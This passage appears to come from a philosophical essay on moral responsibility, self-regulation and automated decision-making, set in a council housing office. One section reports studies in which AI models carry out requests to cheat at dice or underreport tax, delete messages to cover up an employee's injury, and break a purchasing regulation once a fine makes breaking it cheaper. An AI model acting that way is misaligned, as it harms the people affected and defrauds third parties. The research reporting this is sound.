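Taking answerability changes something only if the person can later be criticised for failing to act on it. Suppose the man falls, and the head of housing tells him that she takes responsibility for what the system did. If she ignores his calls the following week and thinks she has broken no obligation, her statement changed nothing. If it worked as Kiener intends, ignoring the calls is now a wrong, like breaking a promise. She also needs access to the system's records and the authority to change how the council uses it, or she has promised things she cannot deliver. Even then, she cannot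 give him reasons that nobody had. She must investigate and tell him what she finds, which may be that nobody can explain his position in the ranking.

### The vulnerability gap

Vallor and Vierkant think that debates about responsibility gaps have concentrated on the wrong problem. These debates usually attribute the gaps to a lack of knowledge and control. Vallor and Vierkant reply that people also know less about why they act, and control their actions less, than they suppose. Stereotypes, hunger and tiredness can influence a person's choices without her noticing. Some of the evidence they cite is weak, such as studies in which flags or words that people weren't aware of seeing affected voting and donations. They acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such findings can be reproduced. But their argument requires only that people often misunderstand why they acted.

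If we hold one another responsible anyway, something else must justify doing so. Vallor and Vierkant, following Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, say that blame and demands for reasons help people become more responsible. They compare responsible agency to mountain biking, because both are skills that take constant practice. Other people's reactions are part of practising responsibility, but they only help if they can affect the person they are aimed at. A machine feels no shame, and the people who build and run it may never meet anyone it harms. The result is a "vulnerability gap", in which no one whom the affected person trusted is exposed to that person's response.

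In the main example, a clinician misses a diagnosis and leaves a patient permanently disabled. Even looking back, she does not know why she missed it. Both she and the patient still know that she must answer for it, and the patient's distress may lead her to check her guesses with a colleague in future. In a second version, the patient uploads test results and an autonomous system makes the same mistake. A medical professional checks samples of the system's work, but she belongs to a large team and has never met this patient. It is unclear whether she, the data scientist or the person who built the model should answer for the mistake.

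Vallor and Vierkant then suppose that the medical professional invented, built and deployed the system alone. She may have no idea why it made the mistake, but she is clearly the one who must answer for it. They conclude that the difficulty in the second version came from dividing the work among many people, more than from missing knowledge and control.

The comparison is persuasive about knowledge but less so about control. The lone inventor cannot predict each diagnosis, but she decides how to test the system, who may use it and when to withdraw it. The professional who checks samples may decide none of these things. The inventor's greater control could explain why she seems answerable.

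Another of their examples supports this doubt. An airline desk agent faces a stranded passenger after an automated system has cancelled and rebooked flights. Ten years earlier, she could have phoned operations and argued the passenger's case, but now she can only read out what is on the screen or point to an app. She bears the passenger's full anger, though both of them know that she does not deserve it and cannot use it to improve anything. Vallor and Vierkant think she suffers a moral injury too, because the situation calls for her to act and she cannot. So exposure to the people affected is not enough without some power to help them. In the housing office, the officer at the counter may face the people affected while the supplier has most of the power to help.

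### Blame without control

The passenger understands how little the desk agent can do, but the public often doesn't see such limits and may blame the person nearest to a machine for a failure she could hardly have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

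One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Filters in the water system had been clogging for some time, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with them. Two workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as intended, but a relief valve stuck open and let water escape. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier.

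The control room had no instrument that directly showed how much cooling water remained. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later identified problems throughout the system, but also wrote in its report that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error, although people had also designed the instruments, postponed the repairs and neglected to regulate the valves.

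Elish's evidence consists of selected accidents, news stories and official reports, so it cannot show how often this happens. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard of the overdoses, investigators had spent months looking for the cause and had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has time to investigate.

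Any scheme that makes answerability a condition of a job risks leaving someone to take the blame for something she can't control. A council could appoint an officer to answer for its ranking system, give her no power over it and let her take the blame when it fails. Kiener's distinction between owing an explanation and deserving blame is meant to protect her, but an angry applicant or a newspaper may blame her anyway.

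### What the law requires of human reviewers

European law is meant to give human reviewers some real power. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

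A decision still falls under Article 22 if an officer routinely approves the top name. European data protection authorities have said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that a token review is not enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone relying on it should check the current text.

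Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, so a system that ranks applicants for public housing would probably qualify.

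These duties do not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their original start date of August 2026. For the listed uses, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. From then on, an officer in an EU country should have the power to override, which the airline desk agent lacks, but Article 14 does not require the officer to speak to the man or tell him why he lost.

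## Holding oneself to one's standards

Self-regulation is the capacity to monitor one's own conduct against one's standards and correct it without outside pressure. The law can let the officer overrule a machine, and a disappointed applicant can ask for her reasons, but nobody questions most lettings. A man who lost a flat because he was curt on the telephone will probably never find out why, and often only the officer can notice that his manner affected her decision.

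### A cycle of four steps

*Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation* (Bandura, 1991) describes how people monitor their behaviour, judge it against their standards and circumstances, and react emotionally to the result. If we make the standard and the correction explicit, we can describe self-regulation as a cycle of four steps. The officer's standard is that need, not manners, should decide who gets a flat. She monitors herself and notices that she has read the polite applicant's file twice and the curt man's once. She compares this with her standard by asking whether she would have reread the first file if that applicant had been rude. Then she corrects herself by rereading the man's file with the telephone notes out of sight. Sometimes she also changes her routine, or even the standard, before the next letting.

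The cycle can fail at any step. One officer may see nothing wrong with rewarding good manners, while another disapproves of it but never examines her own habits. A third may examine hers, compare herself with her laziest colleague and feel satisfied. A fourth may know that she rewards good manners and that it is wrong, and do it anyway, much as a person with an addiction may. The curt man loses in every case, but a training course on favouritism would help the officer who sees nothing wrong more than the one who already knows.

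The cycle also works with bad standards. An officer who believed that single men should always wait could watch herself for leniency towards them and correct it each time. Self-regulation only keeps a person consistent with her standards, so she needs judgement and care to have good ones.

Willpower is the effort of resisting a temptation, and it is only one way to correct oneself. The officer could force herself to be fair to the curt man, or she could remove the temptation by asking a colleague to black out the telephone notes. She might also need a great deal of willpower to clear a backlog at midnight, yet never ask whether she was being fair.

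Obedience can look the same as self-regulation until the orders change. If a council told its officers to favour polite applicants, an obedient officer would do so, while one who held herself to treating applicants equally would object. She may have learned that standard from the council's rules, but it becomes her own if she would defend it without them.

Fear of being caught depends on the chance of detection. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents collected their children late more often after a daycare centre introduced a fine. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) gives the usual explanation, that parents treated the fine as a price for being late. A parent who had been punctual out of consideration for the staff could now pay instead. Most people probably behave well from a mixture of motives, and may not know how much they rely on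 fear of being caught until the chance of detection falls.

### Guilt, and how people avoid it

Guilt is the painful feeling that one has done wrong. In the cycle, it signals that one's conduct has fallen short of one's standards, and anticipating it can stop a person before she acts. The signal can be wrong. Williams's lorry driver feels something very like guilt although he did not fall short of any standard. An officer who felt guilty about every household she turned down would learn nothing from the feeling, since she always has to turn somebody down. Guilt is therefore a reason to check one's conduct, though the check may show that one did nothing wrong.

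People can also fail to feel guilt when they should. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) argued that self-regulation works only when something activates it, and that people have many ways of keeping it inactive while they do things they would normally condemn. He called this moral disengagement. An executioner, for example, might describe his work as babysitting. The same methods work in an office, although Bandura's examples concern serious cruelty.

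| What the excuse is about | How it works | What the officer might tell herself |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Gives it a better name or purpose | "I'm rewarding people who cooperate" |
| Her part in it | Moves responsibility to someone or something else | "The ranking put them first" |
| The harm | Ignores it or makes it seem small | "He'll get the next one" |
| The person harmed | Blames or belittles him | "He could have been civil" |

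The students who hurt someone under orders also reported feeling much less responsible for it, and a ranking system makes it especially easy to shift responsibility. But "the ranking put them first" may be a fair excuse if the council forbade the officer to change the ranking. She can test the excuse by asking whether she would accept it from a colleague, or whether she would mention the ranking at all if the letting had won her praise.

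Bandura's list does not show that excuses cause bad conduct, because a person may act first and find the excuse afterwards. To test whether excuses do cause it, an experimenter would have to make an excuse easier or harder to find before people act, and see whether their behaviour changes.

### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, did something close to this by varying how people gave instructions to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported the results, and were paid one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

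The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to delegate the reports to a machine in one of three ways. One group wrote a rule for each face of the die, so a cheat had to specify, for instance, that the machine should report a six whenever the roll was a one. Another group trained the machine by choosing among example reports from an honest player, an occasional cheat and someone who always reported a six. The third set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second study, with 801 participants, let people in the machine groups choose whether to delegate or report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and the figures for the machine groups include only those who did.

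| Method | People, first study | People, second study | Honest, both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | 152 | 205 | about 95% |
| Writing explicit rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| Choosing the training data | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| Setting a goal | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

Participants in the first study had no choice about whether to delegate and behaved in almost the same way, so any tendency for less honest people to choose delegation cannot explain the results.

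The lowest figure needs care because Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they set the dial to maximum accuracy, so anyone one notch away counted as a partial cheat. If everybody had set the dial at random, one in seven, or 14%, would have counted as honest. But the participants were not choosing at random, since between a third and a half of them chose maximum profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

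The three machine groups differed mainly in how explicitly a person had to state the wrongdoing. Somebody who tells a machine to turn ones into sixes can hardly miss that this is lying. If she moves a dial towards profit instead, she can get the same money without specifying the lie herself. Her instruction then doesn't look like anything her standard forbids, so she may never reach the step in the cycle where she compares her conduct with that standard. The pattern fits Bandura's account of renaming and displacement. But the researchers found no clear pattern when they asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, so what went on in people's minds is still conjecture.

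Honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, so vagueness does not explain the drop. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Perhaps it is easier to write a dishonest rule about numbers in general than to look at a one and report a six, ten times over.

The researchers measured what people did in one session, for a gain of at most 25 cents. They did not test whether those who used the dial were more likely to lie the next day, so the experiments do not show that delegation makes people less honest in any lasting way. The results are better evidence about how the form of the instructions affects behaviour than about lasting changes in the people who give them. A council should take them seriously when it buys software, because a manager who can move a slider from "greatest need" towards "fewest rent arrears" can keep poor families out of council flats without writing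 a rule that says so.

### When the delegate refuses

In another study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die task in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. There was no evidence that they asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human. The researchers repeated the exercise with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it to the Red Cross. Here they found a small difference, with participants on average wanting a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%.

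The larger difference was in how the agents responded. The researchers gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to new participants, 975 in the die task and 869 in the tax game. Participants in the die task could earn up to 50 cents by doing what the writer wanted. The Max Planck Institute reports that people carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating in that task, and GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax game, people carried out 26% and GPT-4 carried out 61%.

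Agents who refused a dishonest instruction were not always honest. In the tax game, many of the human agents were willing to cheat for a stranger, but not as much as he had asked. The working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues reports that when the instruction was to declare nothing, people and GPT-4 each declared the full income in 35% of cases. People declared part of the income in another 39% of cases, compared with only 4% for GPT-4.

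Even half-hearted refusal is a useful check. When a person delegates to another person, either one's standards can stop a dishonest plan. Suppose a housing manager wants to pass over a family because he dislikes the father. If he asks a clerk to lose their file, she may refuse, and her refusal may also make him reconsider the request. This second effect is familiar, though the experiments did not test it. If he can get the same result by adjusting the software, only his own standards can stop him.

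People can easily avoid this check by choosing whom to ask. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants who could pick an agent based on its earlier reports preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar result from an experiment without machines, in which people who had to share money through a representative tended to choose the one who would give away least. Human refusal may also be rarer at work than in the experiments, where people who refused lost a few cents and did not risk their jobs.

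### Tests of newer models

Köbis and colleagues tested four models, all of which their developers have since replaced. Without extra safeguards, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%. The researchers then added warnings of different strengths. Any of these warnings made GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly honest. The other three became mostly honest only when the user's own instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting the die, which a user who wanted to cheat would be unlikely to add.

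Newer tests have found large differences between models. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested sixteen models as message monitors at a fictional bank, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. In the scenario, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement and writes to a colleague that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive then tells the AI to delete the employee's messages. Over ten runs each, twelve models complied at least half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time.

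Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to cover up violence but cheated at dice for almost anyone who asked. A model's record on dramatic crimes may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles small dishonesties, which are far more common in an office. Rivasseau acknowledges that some models may have recognised the test because the fictional crime is so obvious.

Okamoto and colleagues had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and recommend a supplier of printer toner. A state regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Across all the conditions, the models recommended a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time, depending on the model.

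When the assistant's instructions stated the requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied. Another version added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, although five models still complied every time. As in the daycare study, a penalty seems to have turned a requirement into a cost for some models. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule.

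Other results also vary by developer. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to write persuasive material on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out 24% of the requests that would break a moral duty, and Grok 4.2 carried out many requests that other models refused. Three AI models, including Opus 4.7, graded the answers.

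Not all machines do what they are told, though the die task might suggest that they do. Whether a machine acts as a check now depends on which model someone buys and what instructions surround it. Neither Rivasseau nor Okamoto and colleagues put people in the same situations, so their results cannot show whether the better models refuse as often as a human clerk would. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal to require refusal by designing "Law-Following AIs" that reject illegal orders, even from the people they work for. This would help with fraud, but it would not address much of the unfairness in a housing office, because that unfairness is legal.

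### The extended will

Machines can also help people keep to their own standards. If the officer knows that a pleasant voice sways her, she could set the housing system to hide all telephone notes until she has recorded her choice. This is a form of precommitment, which means restricting one's later options so that a foreseeable temptation has less effect. She could also ask for a reminder to reread the losing file, or for a monthly count of how many flats went to people who had telephoned. The count would help her monitor her decisions, because she cannot see such a pattern in any single file.

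The philosophers Heath and Anderson (2009) argue in *Procrastination and the Extended Will* that people depend on this kind of help all the time. In their view, people who keep procrastination in check do so through a "distributed will" that includes supports in their surroundings and from other people. According to the iProcrastinate Podcast's (2011) notes on an interview with Anderson, successful people arrange their lives so that they need less willpower. James Surowiecki (2010) connects the idea with the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw a person as several selves bargaining for control. On that view, outside tools help the self that made the plan against the one that would abandon it.

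Some evidence suggests that delegation to a machine can work in this way. In a collective-risk game, players must together put enough money into a common fund or risk losing what they have kept. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved more cooperatively when artificial agents played for them. This is likely because someone who chooses an agent in advance cannot lose her nerve halfway through and hold back her money. The result is compatible with the finding from the die task, because dishonesty earned people money there, whereas in this game everyone risked losing money if the group failed.

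Mark White, who co-edited the book containing Heath and Anderson's essay, objects on Kantian grounds. He sees procrastination as a failure of will, and thinks people should strengthen the will instead of relying on outside controls that let it weaken. Experiments could test whether such controls do weaken the will. But even if they don't, one could still ask whether the officer controls herself when a computer hides the notes from her.

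Anderson's page on *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy* suggests an answer by separating legislative autonomy, which concerns choosing one's intentions, from executive autonomy, the ability to carry them out. Anderson thinks outside supports can strengthen executive autonomy. On this view, the officer who hides the notes controls herself with the help of a tool, just as someone who wears glasses still does her own reading.

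The view is plausible as long as the standard is hers. Compare her with an officer who wants to read the notes but cannot, because the council has hidden them from everyone. Both officers allocate flats equally fairly while the system works. If a software update makes the notes visible again, she will report the fault or cover the notes with paper, while the other officer will read them. We can therefore test whether a person's control is her own by looking at what she does when the device fails, and she may pass this test even if she cannot manage well without the device.

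An officer's control is harder to call her own when a device also does the monitoring and supplies the standard. Suppose the supplier adds a warning that appears whenever its software detects possible favouritism. If she corrects every case it flags but never otherwise examines her decisions, she is only responding to the warning. She may go on favouring applicants who write well, because the supplier never thought of that, and she has little chance of noticing if she doesn't monitor herself.

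A precommitment must also be difficult to undo. In the purchasing experiment, a note from a manager with a tight budget could be enough to make the assistant drop the rule. If the officer can get her own assistant to show her the notes just by asking, she has only a reminder. A lock that nobody could open would be worse, because one day the notes may include a message from the man saying that he has fallen. The system could instead require her to type a reason before opening them, so that she could still read them when she needed to but would be embarrassed to do so without a good reason.

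## Whether the five capacities come apart in people

The officer who hides the telephone notes from herself cares about her applicants and has good standards, but she does not trust her own self-control. Most people are likewise stronger in some capacities than in others. It is harder to say whether anyone could lack one of the five capacities entirely and still exercise the others normally. Philosophers have approached this question by asking whether there are several kinds of moral responsibility, while clinicians have studied people with particular disorders and injuries.

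### Three kinds of responsibility or one

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued that people hold one another responsible in three distinct ways. He developed the idea in a 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, about people who seem responsible in some respects but not in others. In a review of the book, Talbert (2016) explains that each kind of responsibility involves a different capacity and prompts different feelings in other people.

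| Kind | What others assess | Capacity it requires | Typical responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Having lasting cares and commitments that show in one's conduct | Admiration, disdain |
| Answerability | Judgement | Comparing the reasons for doing something with the reasons against | Approval, disapproval |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Seeing other people's interests as reasons, or feeling what they feel | Gratitude, anger |

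Shoemaker's capacities only partly match the five. Attributability covers much of authorship and some of care, since what a person cares about is part of her character. The ability he requires for answerability is closer to judgement, and regard for others is another part of care. None of his capacities corresponds specifically to self-regulation.

Shoemaker thinks his division explains why people have mixed feelings about some adults. He suggests that some autistic people can compare reasons well but have difficulty with empathy, which would make them answerable but not accountable. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may be poor at comparing reasons but fully able to feel what she has done to someone else. It would make sense to be angry with her but not to criticise her judgement.

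Bennett (2018), in *Shoemaker on Sentiments and Quality of Will*, finds it unclear what argument supports exactly three kinds of responsibility. *It's (almost) all about desert* lists the number of kinds among five basic disagreements in the field.

Smith (2012), in an article also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replied that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She argues that people are responsible for whatever reflects their own judgements about what matters, because others can in principle ask them to justify it. This includes their fears and what they fail to notice, but not their height. She holds that attributability without answerability is not responsibility, and that accountability is answerability for breaking an obligation to someone.

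Smith makes the point about accountability with two of Shoemaker's stories. In one, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she has hinted for years that she wants something else, and she gives up in disappointment. In the other, Martha discovers that George has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks that George is merely answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs. Smith imagines that Martha finally loses her temper about the carnations. Her reaction has changed although George has not, so it cannot determine which kind of responsibility he bears.

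This is a good objection to inferring kinds of responsibility from kinds of reaction. It is a weaker objection to the claim that different capacities underlie them, because George presumably has all of those capacities. To test that claim, we need cases in which a person lacks at least one of the capacities.

### The spider and the murderer's mother

Suppose a man is afraid of spiders but sincerely believes that they are harmless. People may criticize him as irrational. Shoemaker argues that the man cannot answer for his irrationality, because it does not reflect any judgement of his. The man doesn't think there is any reason to hold conflicting attitudes, so asking him to justify the conflict would be pointless, although the irrationality is certainly his.

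Smith replies that being responsible for one's irrationality just means being responsible for the attitudes that conflict. She compares irrationality with racism. If a woman is responsible for her contempt for people of another race and for refusing to hire them, nobody needs to ask whether she is also responsible for her racism. Smith admits that the comparison is imperfect, since contempt is objectionable on its own, whereas the man's fear and belief might each be unobjectionable alone. She also limits her claim to ordinary fears and does not hold people responsible for genuine phobias.

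*Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs, 2013) defends Smith with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that people sometimes accept the question "Why?" as appropriate and reply that they had no reason. Hubbs concludes that the man can be answerable for his fear even though he has no answer. Shoemaker objects that a demand makes sense only if the person can meet it. But asking the question may still help, because if the man realises that he has no reason to be afraid, he may decide to tackle the fear, for example by holding a spider.

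Smith's argument is the stronger one here, but Shoemaker's other example is harder for her to answer. The mother of a serial killer judges her son to be a worthless human being but cannot stop loving him. Shoemaker thinks that the mother's love shows a great deal about who she is but is not based on reasons, so she would have no answer for someone who asked her to justify it.

Smith doubts that the mother's love is groundless. A woman who gave her baby up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would probably not feel this way about the killer he became. Smith infers that the mother's years with her son give her reasons to love him, even if other considerations outweigh them. Shoemaker replies that the years may explain her love without being her reason for it, as a fall explains a bruise. A possible test is whether her love would weaken if she learned that her fondest memories of him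 were false, but if it did not, Smith could say that it rested on other memories.

Smith calls her own response unsatisfying and says she sees no rational way to settle whether every attachment of this kind rests on a judgement. She does not think the available psychological experiments settle it either.

Smith therefore asks whether attributability without answerability would count as responsibility. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) can explain much of how someone treats others. Yet if fear of contamination keeps a woman from leaving her house, and so from ever visiting a friend in hospital, people who know about her condition do not call her a coward or a disloyal friend. Smith concludes that a trait can explain a person's conduct without making that person responsible for it. This is a serious problem for Shoemaker. Smith acknowledges that her own view faces a similar problem, because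 a woman with OCD does seem to judge that doorknobs are dangerous.

Both accept that the mother can love her son despite her considered judgement of him, much as the mother in Frankfurt's example could not give up her child. Care can therefore persist when a person's explicit judgement opposes it. The two disagree about whether a less conscious judgement supports the love and whether to call the mother responsible for it, but these disagreements matter less to whether the capacities can be separated.

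### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines antisocial behaviour with shallow emotions and a lack of empathy and guilt. Wonderly describes the usual diagnostic checklist in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*. It has twenty items, each worth up to two points. A score of 30 is enough for a diagnosis, and the average person scores about four. Fewer than one person in a hundred has the disorder.

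People with psychopathy usually have normal intelligence and can tell an interviewer that assault is wrong. They seem to lack regard for others, meaning a sense that another person's suffering is a reason not to cause it. A rapist who scored high for psychopathy told the psychologist Robert Hare that he did not really understand his victims' fear, adding, "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

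Experiments on what psychopaths understand about right and wrong have given mixed results. By the age of four, most children can tell that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. Early studies found that psychopaths had trouble with this distinction, but they did fairly well on a later version of the test.

In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong reports tests of prisoners' automatic reactions. A word such as "murder" normally triggers a negative response in less than a second, too fast for people to control. Prisoners who scored high on psychopathy showed little or none of this response to moral wrongs, but reacted normally to other unpleasant things. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths know moral rules without appreciating them. This is plausible, but someone with a weak automatic reaction might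 still be able to appreciate a wrong if he stopped to think about it.

Other research suggests that psychopaths can empathise but seldom do. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, cite studies in which psychopathic offenders did not empathise spontaneously but did so when researchers encouraged them. If so, they differ from other people more in how much they exercise empathy than in their capacity for it. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, criticises Shoemaker on related grounds. Shoemaker infers from psychopaths' emotional deficiency that they are insensitive to moral reasons, and concludes that they are not criminally responsible. Finlay finds the key terms ambiguous, and contends that the argument either uses them in different senses at different steps or conflicts with the evidence.

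It is also unclear whether psychopathy leaves judgement intact. Hare describes a man who realised on his way to a party that he had forgotten his wallet. He wanted beer and did not want to walk home, so he robbed a petrol station with a piece of wood and seriously injured the attendant. Wonderly reports that the philosopher Jeanette Kennett takes such behaviour as evidence of a wider failure of practical reasoning, because the man took a serious risk for very little gain. Others reply that psychopaths miss certain kinds of information but can choose suitable means when they have it. Until someone settles this, psychopathy is poor evidence that a person can have good judgement without care.

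In another review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, Abelson (2016) reports that Shoemaker considers psychopaths fully responsible in the sense of attributability, partly responsible in the sense of answerability, and not responsible in the sense of accountability. Shoemaker thinks that being angry at someone means demanding that they appreciate what they have done, and that psychopaths cannot meet this demand. Talbert doubts that all anger has this aim, because people stay angry with a committed Mafioso who will never listen, and even with the dead.

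### Addiction

Addiction appears to impair the capacity for control. A man who drinks heavily may know that he should stop, love the daughter he keeps disappointing and be ashamed each morning. His standards, his care for her and his monitoring of himself all seem intact, but he fails to correct himself.

Addiction rarely removes control completely. In a 1994 trial, Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave the same counselling to forty people who were dependent on cocaine, and gave half of them vouchers for each drug-free urine sample. The voucher group stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6.0 weeks for the others. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to narcotics in Vietnam and found that only about one in eight relapsed within three years of coming home. The soldiers had left behind the places and people they associated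 with the drug, so their recovery may not be typical. Even so, both studies suggest that addiction makes control more difficult and more dependent on circumstances.

It is also unclear whether the man still thinks he should not drink at the moment he drinks. The philosopher Richard Holton has argued that temptation often works by changing a person's judgement before it defeats his will. At noon, the man thinks he should not drink, but by nine that evening he thinks one glass will do no harm. If so, he acts on his judgement at the time but has lost the ability to keep it steady. Researchers would have to ask people what they think during a craving, because what they say the next morning is poor evidence.

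### Scrupulosity

Scrupulosity is a form of OCD in which the obsessions concern morality or religion. In a familiar pattern, a driver feels a bump and worries that he has hit someone. He drives back, finds nobody, sets off again and wonders whether he looked carefully enough. By his fifth trip back, he has left his daughter waiting outside her school for an hour.

The driver seems to have too much care and self-monitoring. He worries about a stranger's life and examines his own conduct more thoroughly than most people ever do. But he cannot tell when he has checked enough, which is a failure of judgement, and the checking crowds out his concern for his daughter. Jesse Summers and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Clean Hands?* (2019) that scrupulous people act more from anxiety than from the moral considerations they cite. On that view, it is wrong to say the driver cares too much, because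 another trip relieves his fear of being guilty but does nothing for a pedestrian.

Most of the evidence on scrupulosity comes from case histories and questionnaires, which make it hard to tell care from anxiety. Shoemaker and Smith also disagree about the condition. According to Talbert, Shoemaker thinks some scrupulous behaviour is attributable to the person, because the obsession fits with what the person values. Smith thinks people are not responsible for OCD in any sense.

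### The patient who knew what to do

The best-known evidence that moral reasoning can survive when conduct collapses comes from a single patient, EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was a senior accountant at a home-building firm. When he was 35, surgery to remove a tumour damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

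EVR was prudent and responsible before his operation. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, report that afterwards he lost his job because he was unreliable, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, divorced, had a short relationship with a disreputable partner and finally moved in with his parents. *Economic and social values in the brain* adds that he could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing restaurants' menus and seating plans. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on nearly all standard tests of intelligence, language and attention.

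In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave the patient problems about social and moral life. He could suggest ways of handling awkward situations, foresee their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at a normal adult level. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio calls him Elliot and recalls that, after listing many options, Elliot said he still wouldn't know what to do.

EVR could still describe options and argue about them, but he could no longer reliably choose a sensible one and commit to it. Damasio proposes that emotional signals normally help people rule out bad options, and that the injury had cut EVR off from these signals.

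Studies of larger groups partly support this explanation. In one gambling task, people draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Healthy participants gradually learn to avoid the bad decks, and they sweat slightly before choosing from them. Patients with damage like EVR's keep choosing the bad decks and show no such reaction. But Schneider and Koenigs report conflicting results. One study found that patients felt less regret after a losing gamble, while another found normal regret in patients whose injuries did not extend into a neighbouring area. In a study of open-ended problems, patients thought of fewer workable solutions than other people, although EVR had done well at a similar task. The contrast between EVR's life before and after surgery is persuasive, but the abilities he retained may not be typical of patients with similar damage.

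His answers in the laboratory were also hypothetical. *The role of social cognition in decision making* contrasts two results from patients with this kind of damage. In imaginary dilemmas, they were unusually willing to kill one person to save several, which looks like unemotional calculation. But when real money was at stake, they were unusually likely to reject an unfair offer, even though refusing left them with nothing.

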